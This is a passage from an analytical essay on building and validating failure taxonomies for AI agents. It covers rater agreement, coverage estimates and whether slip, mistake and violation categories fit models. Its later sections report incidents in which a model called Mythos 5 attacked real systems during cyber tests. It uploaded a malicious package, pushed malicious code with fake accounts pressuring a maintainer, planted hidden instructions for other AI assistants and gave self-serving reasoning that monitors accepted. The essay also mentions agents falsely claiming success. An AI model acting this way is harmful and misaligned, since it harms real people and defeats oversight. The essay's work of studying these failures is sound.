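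| Category | What it covers | Kappa between people | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | Right answer with sound, complete reasoning | 0.852 | 90.3% |
| Hollow convergence | Right answer with incomplete or unverifiable reasoning | 0.723 | 82.2% |
| Shortcut collapse | The model skips required steps or makes unjustified leaps | 1.000 | 80.6% |
| Premise hijacking | The model reasons correctly from a false assumption | 1.000 | 38.8% |
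| Overcounting | The model passes the right answer and carries on | 1.000 | 7.7% |
| Confidence snowballing | One early error spreads through otherwise sound reasoning | 1.000 | 0% |

All 21 disagreements between the people were about whether a correct answer had enough reasoning behind it, and none were about the four kinds of wrong answer. The judges, however, disagreed about all 36 answers counted under confidence snowballing. The overall agreement figure doesn't show the judges' disagreement because "no failure" and "shortcut collapse" were much more common.

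Oladri and colleagues measured agreement among people and among judges, but not between the people and the judge that labelled the 30,000 answers. That comparison would have been the most useful, because the human kappa, which they take as evidence that the taxonomy is sound, doesn't show that the judge applied the taxonomy as the people did.

Part of the problem may be that the published examples mark correct answers as wrong, which could confuse raters who learned the categories from them. In the example for confidence snowballing, Sam has 12 marbles, John has three times as many, and the model is asked for the total. The model correctly answers 48, but the paper marks this wrong and calls Sam's 12 an error. In the example for shortcut collapse, a car travels at 60 mph for 2.5 hours, and the paper marks the correct answer, 150 miles, as wrong.

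The disagreement affects one of the study's main findings. In the smallest model, the strongest form of quantization raised shortcut collapse from 44% to 78% of wrong answers and reduced confidence snowballing from 15.8% to 0.2%. Oladri and colleagues treat the fall in snowballing as only suggestive because the judges never agreed on that category. The rise in shortcut collapse is more secure, because even if every snowballing case were counted as a shortcut, the share of shortcuts would still have risen from about 60% to 78%.

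### Accepting a label is easier than choosing one

Some studies measure agreement by asking reviewers to accept or reject labels that someone else proposed. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search for the causes of faults in cloud software. In one part of the study, an annotator labelled the failures in each run, with a language model's help where appropriate. Two reviewers then accepted or rejected the labels in a sample of 180, and a senior author settled their disagreements. The reviewers agreed on 97.2% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.53.

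These figures imply that both reviewers rejected the same three labels and disagreed about another five. The 97.2% agreement therefore reflects how rarely they rejected a label. The results for the agents' queries were similar. Reviewers checked 1,000 labels describing a query's purpose and agreed on 98% of them, with a kappa of 0.73.

A reviewer may accept a proposed label that they probably wouldn't have chosen themselves. If a model proposed "tool error" for the unapproved $240 refund, two reviewers might both accept it because the approval request did time out. They might also both accept "rule broken" if the model proposed that instead. The reviewers would agree in both cases, but two people working without a proposal could easily choose different labels. Reviewers who see only the proposed labels also can't measure how many failures the annotator missed.

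This kind of review is still useful for finding obvious mistakes with little effort. The senior author's decisions left 95.6% of the failure labels unchanged, which is reasonable evidence that most of them were defensible but much weaker evidence that the categories are distinct.

In another part of the same study, two authors separately assigned codes to 154 failed runs and chose exactly the same set for 144 of them (93.5%). This measure is strict because one extra code counts as a disagreement, and the runs had at least three codes on average. But the two authors had developed the codebook together from failed runs, apparently including some of these, so the high agreement may come as much from their shared experience as from the written definitions.

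### Disagreement about the category

Raters can disagree because two categories cover the same behaviour. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, a study of agents on 54 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Two separate panels of three people labelled 182 failed runs using 18 categories. Pooled kappa was 0.66, but kappa was below 0.5 for six categories, which the researchers left out of their main results. The paper's main text instead describes two annotators, 200 runs and 12 categories, so it is unclear exactly what the 0.66 covers.

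The first panel never used three of the six rejected categories. One was "premature termination", in which an agent announces its next action but the run ends before it acts. Another category, "plan over implementation", covers the same situation, and both definitions use the example of an agent that says it will now write a file. A rater who chose one had little reason to choose the other, so more training would probably not have helped. The builders needed to merge the two categories or give raters a rule for choosing between them.

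Shi and colleagues found similar overlaps when they adjusted the category definitions for their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they narrowed "false success claim", which covers agents that wrongly believe they have checked their work, some cases moved to "unverified claim", which covers agents that skipped the check. After 14 rounds of adjustments, the judge reached a kappa of 0.51 against the human labels. This score comes from the same 182 runs they used to adjust the definitions, so the judge would probably do worse on new runs.

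They also report that the judge approached human quality on six categories, with an average kappa of 0.61 compared with 0.71 between the panels. But they chose those six because the judge had scored at least 0.5 on them in the same runs. Some categories may have reached that score partly by luck, so this comparison probably makes the judge look better than it is.

### Disagreement between raters

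Even when a category is clear, raters may differ in training, skill or instructions. In *How2Everything* (2026), Chang, Lo and colleagues asked people whether a model's step-by-step guide contained a critical failure, one that would prevent the reader from achieving the goal. For example, a guide to selling a share of an apartment left out the 30 days the seller had to wait for the co-owners to respond.

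In early trials, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.273. Some raters counted every difference from a reference guide as critical, so a different message on a gift might count as a failure. Others missed clear contradictions in fluent text, such as instructions to cut a board into equal pieces and then put the largest on top. Alpha rose to 0.593 after the researchers improved the training materials, added borderline examples and chose the three raters who did best on a qualification test.

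The experiment can't separate the effect of better training from that of choosing better raters. It does suggest that outsiders need considerable help even with a single yes-or-no question, and may still not reach the agreement that builders report for themselves. Agreement also depends on the task, as alpha was only 0.307 when the three raters had to identify where the first failure occurred.

An LLM judge can be as sensitive to its instructions as a person. The Harbor category "agent timeout" covers runs that exceed their time or step limit. When Shi and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro at length to prefer this category over others, it never chose it, and kappa was zero. When they dropped that instruction and left only the original short definition, kappa was 0.48. Few failures are easier to define than running out of time, so the prompt's wording is a more likely explanation for the zero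 kappa than the category itself.

### Disagreement about the evidence

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, studied agents that carry out research projects from the first idea to the final report, and sorted their failures into 45 patterns. Three experts labelled 50 runs and refined the categories over five rounds, reaching a final kappa of 0.85. This is close to the 0.88 for MAST and the 0.89 in *AgentRx*, but, as with MAST, the categories changed while the experts were learning to agree, which limits what the figure shows.

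Some of the failures can't be seen in the agent's messages. For example, an agent's report may describe a method that its code never carries out, which a rater can only discover by opening the code. An LLM judge that saw only the transcript had a kappa of 0.53 with the experts and a recall of 63.5%. A judge that could also open the code, logs and data files had a kappa of 0.75 and a recall of 80.7%.

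Fei and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra files. That is plausible, but the second judge also followed a detailed rubric and had to redo analyses that failed an automatic quality check. A fairer test would give both judges the same instructions and change only the files they could open. Access to files would also help little with patterns that depend on judging the agent's thinking. The experts agreed less on these patterns, and Fei and colleagues treat their results for them as less certain.

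Raters can disagree because text was accidentally cut short. In Beesetty's study, this caused all four disagreements about whether an answer was correct. In two of them, the inspector saw the final answer, but the native speaker's copy ended before it. Neither rater misread the text they had.

The task itself can also be wrong. One of Beesetty's problems asked what percentage of some puppies had spots. The English version said that Ibrahim's dogs each had 13 puppies "with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out that phrase, which changed the answer from 89% to 11%. Models that answered 11% had solved the problem they received, but the scoring counted them as wrong.

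The sample included 32 answers to the faulty Bengali and Chinese versions. The inspector labelled 27 of them as collapse, while the two groups of native speakers labelled four and eight. Over the whole sample, the inspector found collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group, but the ratio fell to 1.17 without the round that contained the faulty versions. The inspector's apparent strong bias was therefore largely due to a fault in the test.

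Such faults may be common in the difficult tasks from which researchers collect failures. When Shi and colleagues reviewed the hardest candidate tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, they rejected roughly a third as broken. In one group of four tasks, the software never triggered the events that the grading program was waiting for, so the runs timed out whatever the agent did. Two raters could agree perfectly that these runs had timed out, but making the agent faster would not fix them.

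## Coverage and level of detail

A taxonomy's *coverage* is the share of real failures that at least one of its categories describes adequately. A builder can easily raise it by making the categories vaguer. "Agent error" fits nearly everything the refund agent gets wrong, but an engineer learns nothing from it about the payment that went out without approval. Coverage also depends on the system, since the same categories may describe most of the failures in one system and very few in another.

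A taxonomy that has reached saturation, the point at which new runs add no new categories, can still miss failures in systems that its builder did not sample. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) compared failed runs from AutoGen-Code, which writes programs, SWE-Agent, which repairs existing software, and RCLAgent, which looks for the causes of faults in running services. All of AutoGen-Code's failures were of three types: incorrect code, poor division of the task, and running out of rounds. Those types covered 46% of SWE-Agent's failures but only 5% of RCLAgent's.

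The published percentages are consistent with samples of only 29, 39 and 19 failures, so the systems may share rarer failure types that did not appear in those samples. Broader categories could also make the three systems look more alike. For example, "wrong command" could include both faulty code and the faulty measurement queries that RCLAgent often made.

### Estimating the chance of an unseen type

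The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much a sample has missed. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

*P*(next failure is of an unseen type) ≈ *n*<sub>1</sub> / *N*

*N* is the number of failures in the sample, and *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of types that appear exactly once. Suppose the refund company has sorted 200 failures, and six types have appeared exactly once. The estimate is 6 / 200, so the next failure has about a 3% chance of being a type not yet seen.

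This works because a failure drawn at random from the 200 can be treated as the next one to arrive. Its type is missing from the other 199 only if that type is one of the six that appeared once, and the chance of drawing one of those is 6 in 200, or 3%.

The estimate is imprecise at this sample size. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the error for 200 failures is below about 36 percentage points. The guarantee has to hold for any mix of types, so the error is usually far smaller. But another sample could easily have contained three or ten such types, which would have made the estimate 1.5% or 5%.

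The formula also assumes that each failure is an independent draw from an unchanging mix. If the company starts letting its agent issue gift cards in July, the estimate based on June's failures will still be 3%, even though none of those failures came from issuing gift cards.

Clusters of similar failures break the assumption too. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) analyses a process in which each type repeats several times before another takes over. Suppose every type occurs two or three times in a row, and there are so many types that hardly any returns. Almost no type appears exactly once, so after 200 failures the estimated chance that the next one is of a new type is at most 1%. The true chance is about 40%, because a new type begins every 2.5 failures on average. The refund agent's failures could follow this pattern if each software update introduced a bug that spoiled a few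 runs before someone fixed it. The company could count each bug once, however many runs it spoiled, and estimate the chance that the next bug is new.

Nobody can check whether raters agree on a type from a single example, so a type seen once is little better known than one never seen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing reasoning to deployed machine-learning systems, therefore sets a minimum number of examples instead of covering only unseen cases. By Good–Turing reasoning, the share of future failures that belong to types seen exactly once is about 2*n*<sub>2</sub> / *N*, where *n*<sub>2</sub> is the number of types seen twice. If five of the company's types had appeared twice, that share would be 5%, and about 8% of future failures would belong to types with one example or none.

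### What papers and bug reports reveal

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) built a taxonomy of failures in agentic workflows, in which a language model plans a task, calls tools and revises its work as the results come in. They drew on two sources, collecting 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. They then tested the taxonomy's coverage on later cases.

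They drew up categories from the papers first, then applied them to the GitHub records. When several records showed a mechanism that no category described, they added a type and rechecked the earlier records. They froze the taxonomy once they stopped finding new recurring mechanisms. It has 65 types in 16 families, with further labels for the stage of the work, the capability involved, and whether the agent, something outside it, or both were responsible.

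Including only mechanisms that recur keeps the list manageable but excludes the one-off cases that the Good–Turing estimate relies on. The GitHub records also come in clusters, because 301 of the 467 bug reports and proposed code changes that described a failure supplied more than one record. The published counts therefore can't show how many types remain unseen.

In a pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4. After Li and colleagues refined the codebook and fixed the rules, a second person labelled 150 GitHub records and 80 records from papers without seeing the earlier labels. Kappa ranged from 0.61 to 0.79 across the kinds of label. This is a better test than MAST's final labelling rounds, when the definitions were still changing. However, each record described a single failure, so the test did not measure whether both people would find the same failures in a long bug report. With 65 types,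 the 150 records also average only about two examples per type.

The two sources showed very different failures.

| Failure | Share of records from papers | Share of records from GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| An external service or tool fails | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| The agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| The input has the wrong format | 0% | 5.4% |
| The agent misinterprets what it perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |
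| The agent plans badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Any failure while carrying out the task | 30.7% | 77.3% |

Li and colleagues do not claim that these shares show how often each failure happens. A developer can easily report an error message that an agent receives, but a mediocre plan may never lead to a bug report. The gap in the last row stayed about the same when they kept only 22 empirical studies of language-model agents, so the more theoretical papers do not explain it. Someone building a taxonomy from the papers alone would have had no example of wrongly formatted input, which accounts for 65 of the GitHub records.

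To test coverage, they searched for papers that appeared between July 2025 and 24 September 2026. Twelve studies met their criteria and supplied 69 failure records. The frozen taxonomy had a type for 68 of them (98.6%), and the exception was a failure called "context collapse".

One miss in 69 records is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 8%, even if the records were independent, and records from the same paper probably aren't. A bigger limitation is that all the new records came from papers. Papers and bug reports differ so much that a good fit to later papers is weak evidence of a good fit to later bug reports.

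A record could also count as fitting the taxonomy by matching one of its general types, which identify only who or what was responsible. The general type for unspecified failures outside the agent was the third most common type on GitHub, with 77 records.

### Whether MAST should cover these failures

Li and colleagues also checked how many of their failures MAST could express by matching their 65 types to its 14 modes. Types with no match accounted for 63% of the GitHub records. They then inspected 50 randomly chosen episodes and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them. Matching by type had put 33 of the same 50 outside MAST, and the two methods agreed on only 36 episodes. These counts give a kappa of about 0.32, so the evidence that many failures fall outside MAST is much stronger than the evidence about which ones do.

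Many of these failures arguably lie outside MAST's declared scope, so its lack of codes for them would not be a defect, just as a scheme for coding how flight crews cooperate doesn't need a code for bird strikes. Cemri and colleagues set out to explain why multi-agent systems fail, whereas the GitHub collection includes single agents, and 47.5% of its records concern something outside the agent, such as an unavailable service.

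Li and colleagues accept part of this reply. They present the comparison as a test of what MAST can express, not of how well it performs, and say that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents. Their result is a useful warning to a company that wants to use MAST on a single refund agent, but it is weak evidence against MAST as an account of multi-agent failures.

A fairer test would count only failures within MAST's scope. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match MAST's failure modes to three cases in which agents estimated probabilities together. Two cases matched clearly. In the third, agents seeking a consensus settled around a midpoint, and no single mode fitted well. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the third suggests that MAST also has gaps within its scope.

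### Failures in runs that count as successes

A builder who reads only failed runs might never see the unapproved $240 refund. If the customer was entitled to the money, a program that checks only the final payment would pass the run.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such a run a corrupt success. They studied τ-bench, a test in which agents help simulated customers, and found that between 27% and 78% of the reported successes concealed violations. Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations were mostly failures to follow policy, while GPT-5's were more varied. A taxonomy builder who left out successful runs could therefore miss differences in how models fail.

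*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers the reverse case, false success, in which an agent says it has completed a task but the outcome check shows that it hasn't. A sample based on outcome checks will include false successes and miss corrupt successes. A sample based on customers' complaints may miss both, at least until the customer notices that no money has arrived.

Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy does not capture every problem in successful runs. *MASIF* (2026) takes a broader approach and looks in both successful and failed runs for errors that did not decide the outcome.

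#### Failures that users do not report

Ordinary chats rarely have an outcome check, so developers often depend on users to signal a problem. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) studied 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 63% of them as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The user reacted to the failure in 12%, and caught some problems but missed others in the remaining 9%.

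Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight types. In the "confidence trap", the model gives a wrong answer with complete certainty and the user accepts it. In the "silent mismatch", the model gives a plausible answer that serves a different goal from the user's. In the "walkaway", the most common type, the user leaves with the problem unsolved and says nothing.

Complaints would give a distorted as well as incomplete picture of failures. Among the ten most common subjects, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often tell that code doesn't work. Silent mismatches were more closely associated with creative writing. A taxonomy based on complaints might therefore have several categories for broken code but no category for stories that miss the point of the request.

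The 79% share of invisible failures is less reliable than the sample size suggests. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the share was 50%. A user who leaves without complaining may also have got what they wanted.

The annotators had trouble with that distinction. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had a kappa of only 0.16 for the walkaway when they read the transcripts. Their kappa rose to 0.81 when they instead read the same short report of signals, such as a user's frustration, that they and a third model had tagged earlier. The higher figure is weak evidence that the walkaways were real failures, because both models worked from the same report.

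Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from about 42% to below 10%, although Claude Opus 4.6 was both the judge and one of the four models. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this result is less informative. It was almost inevitable because no user replied to the new answers.

#### Agents with private information

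When agents work for different people, even someone who reads every message may miss a failure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent represented a different person or organisation and had private documents and instructions. It identified 20 failure modes in how agents find and delegate work, keep their records consistent, verify claims and behave towards those they represent.

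In one scenario, a customer's agent and a vendor's agent negotiated compensation for poor service. Both recorded the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the problem, and a separate review of its conduct gave it 4 out of 10. A rater would have to know the vendor's instructions to recognise this failure, since another vendor might have allowed the disclosure.

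In another run, an agent wrote a report on whether a property complied with zoning rules and stated that nobody had supplied the rules. The only other agent had them, but the first agent never asked for them. The report scored 0.91. Someone who read only the first agent's trace could mistake its statement for an honest note about missing evidence, so coverage depends on what the traces record as well as which runs the builder reads.

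Shekkizhar and colleagues could detect such cases because they compared the agents' claims with logs of what each agent had and did. They also found that no agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Comparing good and bad runs would have missed this failure because it occurred in all of them. They used automatic tagging to find possible failures and had people check the important ones. They acknowledge that the tagging may have missed others, and they make claims only about which failures occur, not how often they occur.

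### How finely to divide failures

Finer categories describe each failure more precisely, but they are also more likely to overlap, as O'Connor found with the US military's 147 codes. In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) measured how granularity affects performance on a practical task. They collected small models' wrong answers to mathematics problems, then had a language model label the failures and write a critique of each answer. Before a larger model attempted a new problem, they showed it up to five critiques of the kinds of failure most common in its family of models. More useful categories should lead to better-chosen critiques, and so to more correct answers.

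They compared three versions of the taxonomy on four sets of problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Number of categories | GSM8K | MATH | AMC23 | AIME25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94.8 | 82.7 | 34.1 | 23.2 | 58.7 |
| 20 | 95.4 | 84.0 | 35.4 | 24.6 | 59.9 |
| 45 | 95.0 | 83.3 | 34.8 | 23.9 | 59.3 |

Wu and colleagues argue that eight categories lost specific information, while 45 left too few critiques in each. This is plausible, but the differences are small. For the version with 20 categories, the 95% margin was about ±1 point on MATH and ±7.5 points on AIME25. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so a model that answered each problem once could score 23.3% or 26.7% but not the reported 24.6%. It is unclear what that figure averages over. The method also used 20 categories by default, which may have favoured that number.

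Wu and colleagues also shuffled the failure labels so that they no longer matched the critiques, and the average was 57.8. With eight real categories the average was about 0.9 points higher than this, and with 20 it was about 2.1 points higher. If these differences are real, eight categories gave less than half the benefit of 20. But the best number of categories probably depends on how many critiques there are to divide up, and an engineer choosing repairs may need a different number.

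As in the human error studies, the number of categories poorly predicts how well raters will agree. When the two raters in Li and colleagues' study labelled records from papers, their kappa was 0.72 for the 65 failure types but only 0.61 for the five stages of the work. The stage could be harder to identify than the type because the effects of a bad plan may not appear until the agent carries it out.

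*Repair or Resample?* (2026) gave up coverage and detail by merging MAST's failure modes into broader patterns and keeping only the four most common. Agreement was still not high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62 among three annotators who chose the main category for each run.

Potts and Sudhof's taxonomy has only eight types, but two of them, silent mismatch and drift, overlap. In a silent mismatch, the model addresses a different goal from the user's. Drift, as they define it, includes sudden turns to a different but related topic. A rater would struggle to tell the two apart in a conversation with one question and one answer. Kappa for drift was 0.32, even when both annotators read the same report.

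### "Other" categories and hierarchies

An "other" category can expose gaps in coverage, but only if raters are willing to use it. Potts and Sudhof's "mystery failure" category applied to only ten of the 100,000 conversations, which they take as a sign that the taxonomy has few blind spots. But in the category's definition, they instructed the annotator to use it sparingly and to prefer a specific type that fitted "even partially". An annotator who follows this instruction will almost never choose it, however poorly the other types fit. Their agreement table also lists a kappa of 0.84 and 93% agreement for the mystery failure. Those two figures can't both be right for a category this rare, so that row probably describes something else.

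Raters may know what happened but find no category for it, which points to a gap in the taxonomy, or they may be unable to tell what happened, which points to a gap in the trace. A codebook should have a separate label for each case. Li and colleagues' general types are for the second. Their "mixed" label covers failures that the agent and its surroundings both contributed to, as well as failures whose source was unclear, so its total can't show how many failures had two sources.

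Raters should also write a sentence describing each case they put under "other". Suppose they put ten of the refund company's 200 failures there, and the descriptions show that six are unlike any other failure and the remaining four form two pairs. Those six are the types that appeared once in the Good–Turing calculation. If the company records only that ten failures were "other", no type appears exactly once, and the estimated chance of an unseen type falls from 3% to zero.

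A hierarchy lets a builder keep detailed categories without relying on them for every count. The company could divide "payment without approval" into runs in which the agent never asked, asked but got no answer, or asked and was refused. Raters would choose the narrowest category that the trace supports. If they often disagreed about the narrow categories, the monthly report could use the broad one.

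This works only when most disagreements stay within one branch. If one rater chooses "approval service failed" and the other chooses "payment without approval", moving up a level does not resolve the disagreement. The order of the divisions therefore matters. Li and colleagues divide failures first by who or what was responsible, so a rater who sees a failed tool call has to decide whether the agent or the tool was at fault before choosing a type. If the hierarchy began with "tool call failed", the rater could record the failure without assigning fault.

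*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* combines a fixed upper level with detailed codes that vary by system. The upper level separates failures by whether they concern the whole system, a particular role within it, or the subject it works on. Two companies could compare their totals at the upper level but not their detailed counts, because their codes would differ.

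## Whether slips, mistakes and violations can be identified in a language model

A builder could also borrow the categories that psychologists use for people: slips and lapses, in which someone carries out a sound plan wrongly or forgets part of it; mistakes, in which the plan is wrong; and violations, in which someone knowingly breaks a rule. The argument for applying them to language models has four steps:

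1. The human categories sort errors by the process that produced them.
2. Errors produced by different processes need different remedies.
3. Language models have processes comparable to the human ones.
4. The human categories should therefore guide the choice of remedies for language models.

The first claim is true of how Norman and Reason defined their categories, but less true of how investigators use them. The definitions refer to what went on in a person's mind, which an investigator usually has to infer from what the person did.

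There is some evidence for the second claim. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) gives rough detection rates for spreadsheet errors. People catch 85% to 99% of typing and pointing slips, 40% to 60% of wrong formulas, and almost none of the errors in the spreadsheet's overall model, such as a missing cost. Rereading a spreadsheet is therefore a reasonable way to find slips but a poor way to find omissions. These figures show that different errors need different checks, but they are weaker evidence that different errors need different prevention, because one measure can sometimes prevent several kinds. For example, if the refund company's payment software required an approval code for any refund above $200, it would stop the $240 refund whether the agent had forgotten the rule, misread the timeout or ignored the rule.

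The third claim is the hardest to support. An agent does write plans before it acts, and its context (the text it receives as input) works somewhat like a memory. But the same network generates both the plan and the tool call, with no separate system to carry out the plan as a typist's hands do. A wrong tool call may therefore come from the same process as a wrong plan.

### Whether written reasoning reveals intention

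Panko doubted that researchers could recover Rasmussen's levels from a finished spreadsheet, since they would normally need to hear people think aloud as they worked. His doubt also applies to slips and mistakes, which differ in what the person intended. He argued that Norman and Reason's scheme is most natural for observing people at work, and that researchers would have to validate it before applying it to finished products. He also pointed out that some planning errors leave little or no sign in the spreadsheet.

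A model's written reasoning looks like the think-aloud record that spreadsheets lack. A rater would probably call the refund agent's payment a violation if the agent wrote "no approval has arrived, but the customer is waiting", and a mistake if it wrote "the approval went through". But these labels are reliable only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects what actually led to the payment.

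Anthropic changed its account of some failures because of this problem. In July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models regularly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In September the company concluded that this reasoning had been biased, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

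The new account drew on experiments. In the most serious incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's computers. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open, and it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Anthropic reran the model from just before it committed to this plan and added evidence that the internet was real. In 88% of reruns with this evidence, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the target might be real, up from about 11% without it. Yet it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns both with and without the evidence. If the model had taken these actions because it believed the environment was simulated, weakening that belief should have made them less common.

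The belief may still have had some influence. When a tool's output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Anthropic also showed each tool output from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, while the reasoning during the incident clearly recognized such signs for only about 1% of actions. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies had to answer the question, whereas the original model often did not address it and had been given a reason to expect a simulation.

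Written reasoning had a clearer effect on an unreleased research model that broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic reran the model with different opening statements in its reasoning. The model stopped the attack in every rerun when the statement said the environment was real, in none when it said the environment was simulated, and in 14% when it was neutral. Written reasoning can therefore affect what a model does, but a rater can't tell from a single trace whether it did.

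An LLM judge can be misled in the same way. Anthropic tested monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that the monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. A judge classifying failures based on the same reasoning would probably have called the attack a mistake.

### A correct plan with a wrong tool argument

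If the refund agent writes that it will refund order 48213 but enters 42813 in the payment tool, the error looks like a slip. Current taxonomies disagree about where such errors belong. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists tool-calling problems under action, while *UniACE* (2026) treats invalid tool parameters as a decision failure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats incorrect arguments as a symptom of a reasoning error, for which it recommends better prompts and a few examples. These would probably do little to prevent swapped digits, but a program that compared the order number in the tool call with the one in the customer's message would catch them.

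Counts of wrong tool arguments can also group together errors produced by different processes. *Taxi* (2026) reports between 7.0 and 19.3 wrong tool arguments per 1,000 steps, depending on the model family. The category includes file paths that do not exist and requests to open a large file without specifying which lines to read. An agent might miscopy a path it had seen, which resembles a slip, or guess one it had never seen, which is closer to a mistake. Leaving out the line range may be a poor way to search.

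The trace can help separate these cases because it shows whether the agent had the correct value and repeated it in its plan. Rerunning the agent from the same point can also help. If the refund agent enters the wrong number in one of 20 reruns, the error looks like an occasional slip. If it does so in 18, something in its input or training is probably producing the error consistently, such as a tool description that gives order numbers in another format. When counting failures, "the tool call does not match the plan" is a safer category than "slip" because raters can check it without knowing why the mismatch occurred.

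### An instruction lost in a long context

Now suppose the agent read the $200 rule at the start of a long conversation and paid the $240 refund several hundred messages later. This resembles a lapse, but the agent could have lost the rule in two ways.

When a run becomes too long for the model's context, software often replaces the earlier messages with a summary, which is called compaction. If the summary leaves out the rule, the agent no longer has it. An engineer can check for this by reading the summary, whereas an accident investigator cannot inspect a pilot's memory. The remedy is to ensure that summaries preserve rules.

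An agent may break a rule that has dropped out of its context or one that is still there. *Diagnosing with Insights* has separate categories for insufficient context, missed context and unfollowed instructions. Only insufficient context clearly fits a rule that has dropped out. When the rule is still there, raters may struggle to choose between missed context and unfollowed instructions, since both could produce a trace in which the agent acts against the rule.

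To test the effect of a reminder's distance, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5, at points near its harmful actions, that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in its context. The rate fell to 55% when the model had taken one turn since the reminder, 45% after two and 40% after three.

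The model still had the reminder in its context each time. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity overrides the instruction. This resembles the slip of Norman's driver, who set out for the fish store but followed the familiar route home. But the results would look the same if the model gave more weight to recent text. Under either explanation, repeating the rule just before each payment would probably help.

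Asking the agent to state the rule would not show whether it had a lapse. A person who forgot an instruction can often remember it when asked about it, because the question is a reminder.

### An attack on a real software project

A better-documented case of a possible violation comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026, it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other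 AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI could not classify the attack at first. In August, its researchers said they did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

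Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then tried to find out what the model had recognised. They started from a summary of the run, written just before the model submitted its malicious code. It misleadingly called real people "personas", so they replaced this wording with neutral terms. They then added up to 16 statements suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They gave the model each version and either let it continue in a simulation or asked it about the attack.

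With about four added statements, the model usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in each of the 25 reruns.

The answers and the attacks came from separate copies of the model, so what looks like a violation may not be one. A copy asked about harm has to consider it, but a copy working on the exercise may not. The models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested reasoned explicitly about harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack. The answers therefore show that Mythos 5 could recognise the harm from the information it had, but not that it did so while attacking.

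The result also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Mythos 5 may instead have made a mistake, wrongly concluding that the maintainer was part of the exercise. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave poor reasons for saying no. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for Claude, although human developers who use AI assistants often have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" because ordinary mistakes would not all favour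 continuing the task. That seems plausible, but because the maintainer was real, they may have been less likely to notice bad arguments for the correct answer.

Motivated reasoning does not fit neatly into the human categories. The false conclusion makes the attack look like a mistake, but the attack is closer to a violation if the model reached that conclusion because doing so allowed the attack to continue.

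### What would separate an error from a violation

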